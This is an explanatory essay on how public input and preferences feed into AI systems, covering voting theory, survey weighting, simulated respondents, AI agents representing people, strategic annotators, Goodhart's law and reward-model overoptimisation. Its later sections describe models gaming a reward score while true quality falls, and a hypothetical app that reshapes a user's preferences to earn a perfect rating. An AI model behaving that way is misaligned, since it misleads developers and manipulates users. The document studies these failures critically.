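Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. A cycle lane is supported by 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one, while a new bus route is supported by 75 per cent of each. The cycle lane has more support overall, 87.5 per cent against 75, but multiplying the two groups' levels of support gives it a score of 0.19, against about 0.56 for the bus route. This method gives the small group as much weight as the large one, which suits a search for common ground but would be a strange way to decide an ordinary vote.

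Only groups that show up on the map have this protection. Wheelchair users won't show up as a group if they vote like their neighbours on most subjects. If they make up 10 per cent of each group on the map and all oppose a plan that everybody else supports, the plan scores about 0.81 and looks like a strong consensus. Tessler and colleagues write that tools such as Polis process votes better than reasons, so they can miss common ground that nobody has yet put into a statement.

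### Constitutions with public input

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its models partly with a *constitution*, a written list of principles that an AI system uses to evaluate responses. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles using Polis. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, so the average person voted on only about 3 per cent of the statements.

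Staff removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, and kept those with enough support in both groups that Polis found. This excluded demands to put the common good above individual rights, or the reverse, because the two groups disagreed about them. Staff then merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two responses. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

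Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and a comparable one on its own. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. Public input therefore made a modest but measurable difference. However, staff had chosen the threshold for consensus and the final wording, so the test can't separate their influence from the public's.

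In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design methods for public input. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) criticise the programme for several shared, mostly unspoken assumptions and encourage forms of participation from outside the technology industry. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank chatbot responses on value-laden subjects and explain their rankings. It compared their choices with its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave.

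The participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted some of them. It postponed a proposal to allow erotica for adults and rejected one to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences. The published results concern the document's text, so they don't show how much ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI followed this in 2026 with CoVal, a data set that pairs prompts with criteria from the public for judging the responses.

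### Moral graphs

One of the ten teams that OpenAI funded wanted to collect people's values instead of their opinions on rules. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman described the result in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked 500 Americans three divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a girl who is considering an abortion.

A chatbot interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to when giving good advice, and turned the answers into a *values card*. These cards were an early form of the thick models of value that Edelman and colleagues later proposed. Participants then read stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If enough participants said yes, an arrow ran from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows form a *moral graph*, in which values with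 strong support from the arrows count as the wisest for a given situation.

About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not rank highest. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but the study didn't put the same people through an ordinary vote or discussion for comparison. The graph's arrows can also form a circle, as majority preferences can. The study did not train a model on the graph, so the graph's effect on a chatbot's advice is unknown.

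### Measuring whether input changed decisions

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, offer a way to test whether public input makes a difference. They describe an AI system as a function,

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is a user's question, each P is what one person or organisation wants from the system, and Y is the answer. A researcher can then remove some or all of the P's and see how the answer changes.

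Voting theory provides standards for judging the changes. The *participation* standard requires that giving input never leaves a person with a result they consider worse. No AI system is likely to meet this every time, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often it does. They also suggest comparing the system's answers with those it gives without any public input. The system fails this comparison if everyone prefers the answer given without input.

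Suppose a school tests a chatbot on 200 questions, with and without its teachers' guidelines. The answers differ on 60 questions, and the teachers prefer the answer with the guidelines on 42 of them and the answer without on 18. The guidelines did no harm on 182 questions, or 91 per cent. But a chatbot that ignored the guidelines would score 100 per cent, so the school also needs to report how many answers changed. It should also run the chatbot twice without the guidelines to see how many answers change by chance, because language models often give different answers to the same question.

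Collective Constitutional AI comes closest to such a test, since Anthropic also trained a comparable model without the public's constitution. It relied on benchmarks and human raters, but didn't measure whether the participants themselves preferred the new model's answers. People can compare the old and new text of OpenAI's Model Spec, but not two otherwise identical models. Bachmann and colleagues' paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of its own.

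They also recommend looking at many decisions together, because a single test question can't show whether the same minority keeps losing. If a system follows the same 60 per cent majority on 100 questions, the other 40 per cent may lose every time, even though each decision seems reasonable on its own. A proportional system would let the minority determine about 40 of the answers.

Influencing how a model answers is also only one part of influencing AI. Bachmann and colleagues list decisions at every stage of development, including whether to build a system, which training data and objectives to choose, and whether the system is ready for release. Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how a model should behave, but neither project let participants decide whether to build or release it.

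## Can a signal cover people who were not asked or do not yet exist?

About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for Collective Constitutional AI, but a chatbot's behaviour affects far more people. Most of those people are alive and could answer the same questions if asked, though some would answer differently in five years, perhaps because of the chatbot. People born next century can't answer at all. Statisticians have good methods for estimating the views of living people whom a survey missed. These methods help much less when views change, and nobody can check an estimate of what unborn people will want.

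### Adjusting for who answered

Suppose a town has 4,000 residents under 40 and 6,000 older ones, and the council posts an online form about a late-night bus. Of the 1,000 people who fill it in, 900 are under 40. The bus has the support of 70 per cent of the younger respondents and 40 per cent of the older ones, or 67 per cent of everyone who answered. *Post-stratification* instead weights each group by its size in the town:

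(4,000 × 70% + 6,000 × 40%) / 10,000 = 52%

In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues forecast the 2012 US presidential election from a poll of 345,858 users of the Xbox games console. Men made up 93 per cent of the sample but only 47 per cent of the electorate, and the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers divided voters into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and previous vote. Many groups had few respondents or none, so they used a regression to estimate each group's support partly from similar groups. For elderly women in Wyoming, for example, it drew on answers from elderly women elsewhere and from other people in Wyoming. They then weighted each group by its share of voters in 2008, and their estimate came within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual share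 of the vote. Pollsters call this combination of regression and weighting multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MrP.

Like any weighting, this works only if the people who answer resemble the rest of their group. Researchers can't test that assumption, as *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) points out. Suppose the older residents who fill in online forms also go out more at night, and only 30 per cent of all older residents want the bus. True support is then 46 per cent, but the adjusted figure shows a majority. Wang and colleagues knew each person's party and previous vote, which left little room for such differences. Few facts predict a person's view of a bus route as accurately.

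MrP also requires the size of every group. To protect privacy, a census office may publish how many residents are young and how many are graduates, but not how many are both. Suppose half of a town is young, half are graduates, and support for a plan is 80 per cent among young graduates and 40 per cent among everyone else. Total support could then be anywhere from 40 per cent, if no young person is a graduate, to 60 per cent, if every young person is. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, calculates such ranges instead of guessing the missing counts. For several Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas of higher support from areas of lower support.

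### Simulated respondents

Researchers can also ask a language model to predict what missing people would say. They give it a question and a description of a person or group, and treat the prediction as an answer. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure the value of such predictions in real interviews:

r = V / G

V is the variance of one random person's answer, G is the model's average squared error, and r is the number of random respondents who would be as accurate as the model on average. For a yes-or-no question that splits 60 to 40, V is 0.48, summed over both options. A model that typically misses by 10 percentage points has a G of 0.02, so it is as accurate as 24 respondents. A model that typically misses by 7 points is as accurate as 49.

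Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. Each model was worth between 7 and 49 respondents. Adding the best one to a national poll of 1,000 people would reduce the margin of error by less than a tenth of a percentage point. All sixteen combined were worth 50 respondents, one more than the best model alone, because the models share most of their errors. On a larger set of older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. For surveys of Africa and Latin America, the best model was worth 13 to 17 respondents.

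Models did much better when they had some real data. Bang and colleagues also estimated the views of twenty groups of Americans, such as age groups and supporters of each party.

| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents from the group |
|---|---|
| Real overall result, used for every group | 15 |
| Best model alone | 27 |
| Real overall result plus the model's predicted gap | 116 |
| Best model, shown the real overall result | 163 |

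Suppose the model predicts 60 per cent support overall and 70 per cent among young people, but a real poll finds 55 per cent overall. Adding the predicted gap of 10 points to the real result gives 65 per cent for young people. This works because a model that overestimates support in the whole population usually overestimates it in each group too. A pollster could therefore interview a good national sample and use a model to estimate how groups differ, which is much safer than replacing the sample with the model.

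### Lost variety and errors for minorities

A simulation can get overall support for a policy right and still misrepresent the population. Suppose a town has equal numbers of young and older people, and 60 per cent of the young and 40 per cent of the older people want a car-free street. If a model gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their age, every young person says yes and every older person says no. Overall support is still 50 per cent, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100, and the disagreement within each group has disappeared.

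Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* and found that all of them exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent among simulated people. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answer for each demographic group. Asking the models for percentages instead of single answers brought the population totals much closer to the real ones but didn't remove the exaggeration.

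The loss of variety is worse for some countries than others. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared models' answers with survey answers from twelve countries. The most accurate model kept half of the human spread overall, measured by standard deviation. It kept 70 to 87 per cent in rich Western countries but only 11 per cent in Nigeria, so a planner who relied on it would see near-unanimity where Nigerians disagree. Training models as assistants seems to be one cause. In one family of models, the first stage of this training cut the spread from 122 to 59 per cent of the human level and improved accuracy by less than a point.

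Errors also vary by political party and ethnicity. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the views of 340 Americans on vaccines. On vaccine safety, the average error for Republicans was between 1.4 and 2.7 times the error for Democrats. Only 4 per cent of people disagreed that vaccines are safe, but one model predicted that nobody would and another that 34 per cent would. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey company Verasight found that simulated approval of Donald Trump was about four points off overall, while errors for Black and Hispanic respondents averaged roughly 15 points.

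Collecting much more information about each person can improve predictions only slightly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 new measures. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for models given only demographic facts. The twins were less accurate for poorer and less educated people. Long interviews may work better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes agents built from two-hour interviews that predicted people's survey answers 83 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached 74 per cent.

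Newer models get broad patterns right more often than not. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of about 79 to 83 per cent of group differences, with a prediction of no difference counted as half right. Gallup is now testing where simulated responses are reliable. The Pew Research Center interviews only real people, partly because of errors like these and partly because, according to its *Q&A*, polls give the public a voice. Better models could reduce the errors but wouldn't address the second reason, because predicting someone's answer doesn't give that person a say.

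### Agents that speak for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried to give people a say through AI agents that represent them. Each agent interviews one person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Every agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI writer revises the group's policy as the discussion goes on.

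In early trials with simulated people, the agents agreed on written policies as soon as they could. The researchers therefore switched to a task that made conflict unavoidable, dividing a budget among four priorities as a group. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

The main experiment had 746 American participants, after the researchers excluded 68 who failed an attention check. Each person tried three processes in random order, on randomly chosen topics:

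- *Direct discussion*: the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people.
- *Pluralistic agents*: an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion.
- *Single AI*: one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using four mock interviews for the other views.

Participants rated direct discussion 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The next table shows how much higher direct discussion and the agents scored than the single AI, in standard deviations.

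| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share of gap recovered by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

Anthis and colleagues emphasise the 68 and 82 per cent figures. The agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness, but the agents recovered less of the gap on the other two measures of satisfaction. In the direct discussion, each participant was the only human among AI agents, which some found hard to keep up with. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which nobody in the study had tried, they were evenly split.

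In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, the researchers varied the agents at random and measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one wanted by the person it represented. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 per cent each, a fifth of the money has moved and the match is 80 per cent. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them plainly. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5, and less if they were built on Mistral Large.

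This is a serious problem for fairness, because people who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could move the result towards their own wishes. Organisers could fix the length of messages and use the same model for everyone, though the study didn't test such rules with human participants. About 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Participants were also reluctant to be represented too politely. Those with less cooperative agents rated them more favourably relative to direct discussion, and one felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

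The study measured whether people liked the process, not whether the budgets served the wider public. Each agent also needed an interview with the person it represented. The method could therefore represent someone's views in many discussions they have no time to attend, but it can't represent people who haven't been interviewed.

### Preferences that change

Taking part also changed what people wanted. Participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. An agent that keeps arguing from the original interview may soon defend views the person no longer holds.

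In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that preferences change in this way all the time. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and broad values. Someone may want to watch another video now, get a good night's sleep, and be a reliable colleague. Hunger, age, past choices and the wording of a question can all shift the balance between these preferences. AI systems also influence preferences, because they select what people see and respond to what people do.

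In a standard model of planning, an action changes the world and a fixed function scores the result. To allow for influence, a modeller can make the person's preferences part of what the action changes. The score then depends on when those preferences are measured. Write xₜ for the outcome at time t and uₜ for the person's preferences at that time, with u₀ for those held before the system acts and T for the end. A designer could maximise any of these:

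earlier preferences: u₀(x₁) + u₀(x₂) + … + u₀(x_T)

preferences at the time: u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u_T(x_T)

later preferences: u_T(x₁) + u_T(x₂) + … + u_T(x_T)

The three totals are equal if preferences stay fixed, but can lead to different actions if preferences change. Suppose an app helps Eva plan her evenings for a year. The table shows the rating out of 10 that she would give an average evening.

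| Plan | By her earlier preferences | At the time | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading novels | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Watching short videos | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Learning the violin | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Someone who prefers novels might come to prefer videos while using an app, and later prefer the violin. Setting the app's objective from her earlier preferences protects her from manipulation but also rules out the violin, which she would come to love. Scoring each evening by her preferences at the time rewards the app for holding her attention.

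Later preferences are an unreliable standard if the app can change them directly, even if they otherwise seem the wisest one. Suppose the app filled her evenings with adverts and gradually persuaded her that this was time well spent, so that she rated it 10 at the end of the year. It would get a perfect score for an outcome she would have rejected at the start. A developer who surveyed users only at the end of the year would see nothing wrong.

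One remedy is to allow only plans that do at least as well as the status quo by both earlier and later preferences. If Eva now reads novels, this rules out the adverts, but it also rules out the violin, which scores 4 instead of 6 by her earlier preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight standards of this general kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious.

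Kanwal and Tran would judge a change in people's values by whether it is coherent, well informed, free of manipulation, and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection. This fits most people's view of Eva's case, since learning an instrument seems different from being talked into watching adverts. But her approval on reflection may also be a product of the app. Klingefjord and colleagues reduce this problem in their moral graphs by asking other people whether someone has become wiser, but those people may use the same app.

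Developers could at least measure a system's influence by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing how their stated preferences change over a year. If users of a chatbot that gives short answers come to prefer short answers, and other users don't, the chatbot has probably helped create the preference it satisfies. The comparison wouldn't show whether the change was good, and it would miss influence that spreads between groups through friends or the news.

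Formal guarantees often don't address this issue because they assume that preferences stay fixed. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that an AI system could come within a chosen distance of the best achievable social welfare if it had a sufficiently accurate model of how its actions affect society and enough feedback from a sample of the public. They assume that the same people keep the same preferences throughout, because serving society's interests becomes ill-defined if those interests change. The proof therefore doesn't cover a government that changes what its citizens want.

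### People who cannot answer

Nobody can ask the unborn what they want, and infants and people with severe dementia can tell us little about most policies. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies three decisions that any attempt to follow society's views requires: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to an AI system, because the system would need an answer about standing before it could consult anyone.

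Suppose a town can bury its waste cheaply, which would benefit each of its 1,000 residents by 10 units. In 50 years, the landfill would harm each of 5,000 people by 3 units. If only present residents count, the plan has a net benefit of 10,000 units. If everyone counts equally, it has a net loss of 5,000. A planner might also discount later effects, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer do because people prefer rewards sooner. At a factor of 0.97 a year, harm 50 years away counts for 22 per cent as much, and the plan has a net benefit of about 6,700 units. But people's preference for getting their own rewards sooner is a weak reason to care less about someone born later. No survey of present residents could settle the question fairly, since the people who would be harmed can't take part.

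Measuring the preferences of people who can't speak for themselves requires a *proxy*, someone who speaks for them. Parents do this for young children, and since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. Proxies can change what groups decide. In a Japanese laboratory experiment by Kamijo and colleagues (2017), small groups chose between more money for themselves and more for later groups. About 28 per cent favoured later groups, compared with 60 per cent when one member was assigned to speak for those later groups.

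That result shows that a proxy can make people more generous, but not that the proxy correctly predicts what future people will want. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys in which values differ between generations, partly because people grow up with different levels of economic security. A language model asked to play someone from 2126 would rely on text written by people alive today or already dead. Researchers could test the method by training a model only on text from before 2000 and comparing its predictions with the views of people born since. Proxies are probably most reliable about needs that hardly change, such as clean water, and least reliable about taste and morality, which is a reason to leave later generations room to choose for themselves.

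Present choices also affect how many people will exist, which complicates aggregation. If one policy leads to 10 billion people with a welfare of 6 each and another to 5 billion with a welfare of 8, the first has the higher total and the second the higher average. Average utility is a reasonable guide for a fixed population, but here it would favour the smaller population because its members are better off. Philosophers still disagree about which measure to use, and nobody can settle it by asking the people concerned, since different people would exist under each policy.

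### Infinitely many voters

If new people keep arriving forever, the population is infinite, counting everyone who will ever live. Arrow's theorem applies only to finite populations, and in 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that Arrow's conditions can all hold at once with infinitely many voters.

The rule that achieves this starts with a list of *decisive* groups. In any split of the population into two groups, exactly one is decisive. Any group that contains a decisive group is decisive, and so is the overlap of any two decisive groups. No finite group is decisive. Mathematicians call such a list a free ultrafilter. Society ranks A above B if the people who rank A above B form a decisive group.

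This rule never produces a cycle. If one decisive group ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, the people who belong to both groups rank A above C, and they also form a decisive group. No single person is a dictator, because no finite group is decisive. The rule also respects unanimity and compares each pair of options separately, as Arrow required.

Two years later, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed why this offers little practical escape. If the population is treated as a continuum and divided into 1,000 equal parts, exactly one part must be decisive. If none were, the people outside any given part would form a decisive group. The overlap of all 1,000 such groups would then also be decisive, even though it contains nobody. So a tenth of one per cent of the population can overrule everyone else. Dividing that part again gives a still smaller decisive group, and the division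 can be repeated without end. Kirman and Sondermann called the limit of this process an *invisible dictator*.

Nobody could run such an election either. If odd-numbered voters want A and even-numbered voters want B, one side has to win, but the proof that the list exists doesn't show which. The rule would also be a strange way to represent future generations. Everyone who lives in the next million years is a finite group, so if they all wanted A and everyone after them wanted B, society would have to choose B.

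## What happens when the signal becomes a target?

Once a decision depends on a signal, people have a reason to influence that signal. Voters can misreport their rankings, and officials their results. Even if all the data is reported honestly, a system that pursues the signal may raise it in ways that nobody wanted.

### False rankings

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, making them a dictator, or in some election a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

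One proof uses Arrow's theorem. It starts with a rule that nobody can manipulate and compares each pair of options by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which one wins. These comparisons produce a collective ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so the ranking has a dictator, and so does the original rule.

In the opening section's example of 23 voters, a single voter can change the winner by reporting a false ranking. Under the Borda count, C won with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Nine of the voters rank the options B, C, A. If one of them pretends to prefer A to C by reporting B, A, C, then C loses a point and ties with B on 24. If officials break ties alphabetically, B, the voter's favourite, wins.

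This can backfire if too many voters do it. If two or three of the nine do it, B wins outright. If four do it, A ties with B on 24 points and wins the tie-break, although all nine rank A last. Voters who manipulate therefore need to predict well what everyone else will do, and in a large election one ballot rarely changes the result.

The theorem doesn't apply if preferences are single-peaked, like those of the five legislators who wanted tax rates of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. If the rule is to take the average, the result is 23, and the legislator who wants 30 can get exactly that by claiming to want 65. If the rule is to take the median, the result is 20, and for the same legislator no claim of 20 or more would change it, while a claim below 20 would lower it. Taking a separate median for each of several issues also works, as long as nobody's preferences on one issue depend on the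 outcome of another. Even a slight dependence can make the theorem's impossibility result hold again.

### Exaggerating to a reward model

An annotator can have far more influence than a voter, because developers may rely on only a few dozen annotators. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators. In this version, Ann cares only about clarity, Ben cares only about warmth, and the developer picks the response with the higher total benefit.

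| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total benefit if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total benefit if Ann pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the developer picks A and Ann gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes clarity, the developer picks B and she gets 0.75. She can fake the dislike by favouring the colder of any two equally clear responses. In a more extreme example, one annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and this false claim drives everyone's average benefit almost to zero.

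Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that any strictly strategyproof method, meaning one where annotators never gain by misreporting their preferences, can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable welfare when there are k annotators. Such a method has to follow one annotator, choose only between two fixed options, or pick among such rules by lottery, for example by following an annotator chosen at random.

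They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the behaviour that does best when the medians are as unfavourable to it as those margins allow. If three annotators give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the first claims −10 instead, the average falls from 0.57 to −2.83 but the median stays at 0.5.

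With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. Each annotator's comparisons must also cover every direction in which a lie could push the system. The loss in average welfare, ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from errors in estimating the weights. Going from 25 annotators to 100 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each annotator makes 16 times as many comparisons.

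The median is a good defence against a few liars, but it loses the sensitivity to strong feelings that made averages attractive, and more data may not fix this. Suppose 60 annotators give jokes a weight of 1 and 40 give them a weight of −3. The median is 1, so the method adds jokes, even though the average is −0.6. The proof relies on the median and the average converging as more annotators join, which happens when tastes are evenly balanced but not in this example. It also relies on a system being able to raise or lower each feature independently, but a chatbot can't make an answer both very short and very thorough.

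### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe four forms of it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

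- *Regressional*: the measure includes noise, so the highest scores are partly luck. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a response that scores two points above average is typically only one point better.
- *Extremal*: a pattern that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that.
- *Causal*: raising the measure doesn't raise the thing it went with. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
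- *Adversarial*: someone manipulates the measure on purpose.

People who are rewarded according to a signal may manipulate it, as happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department wanted its clinics to see new patients within 14 days, and it considered waiting times when deciding managers' pay rises and awards. In May 2014 its inspector general reported on 226 new patients in Phoenix, Arizona. According to the official data, they had waited an average of 24 days for a first primary-care appointment, and 43 per cent had waited more than 14 days. They had actually waited an average of 115 days, and 84 per cent had waited more than 14. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list.

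### When a measure leaves something out

A target can do harm even if nobody falsifies anything. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, where people always want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all grow forever. A designer gives a machine a fixed objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the machine pushes that objective as high as it can.

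Suppose an honest clinic divides its effort between speed and care, and each unit of one costs a unit of the other. Zero means an ordinary standard, and the value to patients is

utility = −2^(−speed) − 2^(−care)

The clinic's only target is speed. Each extra unit of speed halves the harm from slow appointments, and each unit of care that the clinic gives up doubles the harm from poor care.

| Speed | Care | Utility |
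|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

At first the target helps, because the clinic was too slow. After the second row, every gain in speed harms patients more than it helps them, and utility falls without limit.

The general theorem needs two conditions for unlimited loss. First, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people. Formally, the set of achievable states at or above any given level of utility must be closed and bounded. This holds, for example, if each attribute has diminishing returns like those in the clinic. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the law stopped care from going below −2, the clinic's utility could never drop below −4.25. Real attributes usually have some floor, so "without limit" is an idealisation, but the floor may be very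 low.

Measuring more attributes doesn't remove the problem if some are still missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and each pair eventually left people worse off than at the start.

### Measuring over-optimisation

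Reward models can fail in a similar way. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model can write three answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. At first, it writes each of the two better answers 49 per cent of the time and the worst one 2 per cent of the time. The reward score gives 60 per cent weight to quality and 40 per cent to a misleading feature that only the worst answer has, so that answer scores highest, at 0.64. As before, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k × score).

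| k | Share of poor answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Mild training improves quality because the score correctly ranks the two common answers, but strong training favours the rare answer for which the score is wrong.

Gao and colleagues first measured this curve carefully. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these, optimised against them, and tracked the large model's score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from where they started, the true gain followed these formulas:

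picking the best of n responses: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond α/β the outputs are worse than before optimisation. Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

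*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

Until 2026 it was unclear how much extra data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves only as √(log N). If the law held exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the highest gain by 41 per cent, and doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would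 take a trillion.

For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but returns diminish steeply under either fit. The pattern persisted when noise changed a third of the labels. By the same theory, the safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so increasing M from 1,000 to 300,000 less than doubles it.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested full training runs on two tasks that are hard to grade. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety. A stronger Claude model served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. When each model instead trained on grades from a copy of itself, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred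 steps. Even at the peak, this training achieved only 8 per cent of the possible gain for stories and 39 per cent for plans.

These experiments all used AI models in place of people, which made it possible to know the "true" score. They therefore leave out any gap between what annotators pick and what they really want, so the loss could be larger with real people.

### Preference collapse

Optimisation can erase a minority's preferences even when the reward model is exactly right. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51 per cent of annotators prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another. The reward model's scores for the two responses differ by only 0.04, but a language model that only maximises the score will give the majority's response every time. *Preference collapse* is their term for this disappearance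 of minority preferences.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this effect. If the starting model writes both responses equally often, the trained model writes the response the majority prefers 51 per cent of the time when k is 1, 60 per cent when k is 10, and 98 per cent when k is 100.

The penalty also preserves whatever imbalance the starting model had. If that model writes the minority's response 99 per cent of the time and k is 1, the trained model will write the majority's response only about 1 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues found such imbalances in two older language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt, the starting model often gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, possibly because longer responses are less probable.

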